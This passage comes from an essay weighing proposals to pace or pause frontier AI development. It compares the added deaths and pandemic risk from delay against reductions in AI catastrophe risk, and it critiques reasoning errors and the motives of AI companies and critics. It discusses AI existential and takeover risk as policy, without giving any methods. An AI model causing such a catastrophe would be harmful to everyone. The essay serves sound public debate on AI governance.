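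Amodei is much less specific about the harm of delay. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, postponing those cures by two years could lead to tens of millions of additional deaths. He mentions lost benefits as a reason not to give up on AI, but when he argues for pacing, he doesn't estimate the benefits that a year or two would postpone. Some of the loss may be avoidable, because the pacing he describes doesn't halt technical progress, and doctors and biologists could keep using existing models.

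His conclusion can survive this omission. With a 10% AI risk and Ord's pandemic hazard, a two-year wait must cut the AI risk by about 0.06 percentage points to lower total existential risk. For someone who counts only the people alive today, it must cut the AI risk by about 1.2 points to be worthwhile. By "greatly reduce" he presumably means more than that. If the AI risk were only 1%, though, safety work could not cut it by 1.2 points, and the deaths he leaves out would make waiting the worse choice for someone who counts only people alive today.

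The measures announced so far would gain much less time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, whereas Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of AI he fears, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

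Even 12 weeks may be an overestimate. Lifland's group expected a 14-day rule for every developer to gain about four weeks at most, presumably because research would continue with older models during each wait. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about four to six months. Amodei's proposed law would then still fall short of the extra year his argument relies on, unless other measures made up the difference.

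### Proposals to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date. But Bostrom points out in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to help. The supergeniuses would take about 20 years to grow up, so the delay would last for decades.

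If they are right about AI, the added risk from that delay hardly matters. Suppose a launch today had a 99% chance of failure. Under Ord's estimate of pandemic risk, humanity has about a 97% chance of surviving another century, so waiting is better if the eventual launch has more than a 1.03% chance of success. Even with a hazard of 1% a year, a chance above 2.7% would be enough. The case for a very long ban therefore depends on AI being almost certain to cause catastrophe. If the AI risk were 10% and the hazard 1% a year, waiting a century would be much worse than launching now, because humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long, compared with a 90% chance of a successful launch today.

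Lifland also wants to stop, though he has a clearer idea of when to start again. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks many years are necessary because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. When he sets out his two main disagreements with Amodei, he doesn't mention what else could go wrong in those years.

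The table shows the harm each delay would cause, assuming Ord's pandemic hazard, an AI risk of 10% and full protection afterwards. The middle column gives the fall in AI risk that would offset the added pandemic risk. The last column uses today's death rate throughout.

| Length of delay | AI risk must fall by more than | Deaths from all causes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, from a 14-day rule for every developer | 0.002 points | 5 million |
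| Two years, the most that Amodei asks for | 0.06 points | 120 million |
| 20 years, one reading of Lifland's "many years" | 0.6 points | 1.2 billion |
| 100 years, one reading of a ban with no end date | 3.1 points | Nearly everyone alive today |

If only existential risk counts, the 20-year delay is easy to defend, since almost everyone who takes alignment research seriously would expect two decades of it to cut a 10% risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. But the delay would also mean 1.2 billion deaths among people now alive, and anyone who proposes it should say why such an enormous loss is worth accepting. Lifland could answer that he puts the AI risk far above 10%, so far more than 1.2 billion lives are at stake if the launch fails.

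### Faults that appear on both sides

The simplest mistake is to compare one option with a world that has no risk. Bostrom criticises writers who liken developing AGI to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe, but humanity would not be safe if it gave up AGI. Häggström compares AI developers to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough and the driver must stop. A stopped car can't fall into the canyon, but humanity could still suffer an engineered pandemic after it stopped developing AI. For the analogy to work, Häggström needs to show that the risk from AI is much larger than the risks that would remain without it.

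Supporters of haste can make the same mistake about life after a successful launch. Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year lifespan does not account for the possibility of a global catastrophe during that time.

People also cite dangers that AI creates as reasons to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that AI systems will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He is discussing how to build AI, and the point is a sound reason for defenders to have good tools. It would be circular as a reason to speed up the whole field, because faster progress would also bring the carelessly built and maliciously used systems sooner.

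The opposite error is to blame AI for dangers that would exist anyway. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order that contained the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. He rightly uses it to support compulsory screening of orders. Using it as evidence for a pause in AI development would be a mistake, because the suppliers would be just as careless during the pause, and a screening law could correct that without delaying AI.

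Another mistake is to judge a short delay by total risks instead of by how much the delay would change them. McAleese did this when he weighed a century of other human-made risks against the risk from AI. People who want to slow down often make the same mistake with AI risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that a researcher left Anthropic because he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. That is a good reason to worry about AI, and perhaps to leave. But if a two-year delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, its benefit is one percentage point. Only a permanent and fully effective ban could remove all ten points, and anyone judging such a ban would also have to count everything else that might happen without superintelligence.

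The hardest fault to notice is treating a case for building superintelligence eventually as a case for building it quickly. Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", is about never building it. The reply doesn't settle whether to build it next year, and he uses separate models to work out the timing. Amodei is less careful. He rejects "stopping or pausing" AI in one sentence, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to stop permanently, but only the first is an objection to a pause, because people who paused for five years could still have the benefits afterwards and might build the AI more safely.

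Yudkowsky and Soares seem to believe that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge, but their title invites the reverse confusion because it sounds like a case for never building it. A reader who took the title literally would see no point in alignment research during the ban, even though that research is one of the main things that could make the ban worthwhile.

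### Who gains from each conclusion

AI companies and their investors gain from speed, and Bostrom notes that some people may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence. Safeguards also cost money. Amodei says the filters that block help with bioweapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors will save money by dropping theirs. Old and seriously ill people have a better reason to want speed, since it might bring them treatments that would otherwise come too late.

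AI companies can also profit from caution. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals for regulation would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a similar reading of the September essay as a ploy ahead of the company's stock market listing, and observes that a slowdown that held everyone in place would suit the two American companies that dominate the frontier. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to shut China out. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* confirms that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips to keep it from overtaking during any slowdown.

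People who warn about AI have interests as well. Safety researchers may receive more funding if the public is alarmed, and anyone who has predicted disaster for years has a reputation to protect.

None of this shows that a conclusion is wrong. Early in 2026 Häggström thought glory and ambition were driving Amodei to press ahead at full speed, while the cynics of September thought commercial interest explained his call to slow down. If suspected motives can explain either conclusion, they are poor evidence against both. His rivals' motives are also hard to infer, since Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed his essay even though a slowdown would restrict their companies too.

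People's interests are more useful for deciding which of their claims need outside evidence. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The belief may be correct, but it concerns how large the AI transition risk is and how fast it is falling, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge either impartially.

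The same applies to what the company says it has done with its time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody outside the company can tell from that number how much safer a future superintelligence would be. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. An assessor with that access and no product to sell could estimate what a delay achieves, and under Amodei's proposal it would be free to publish most of its findings.
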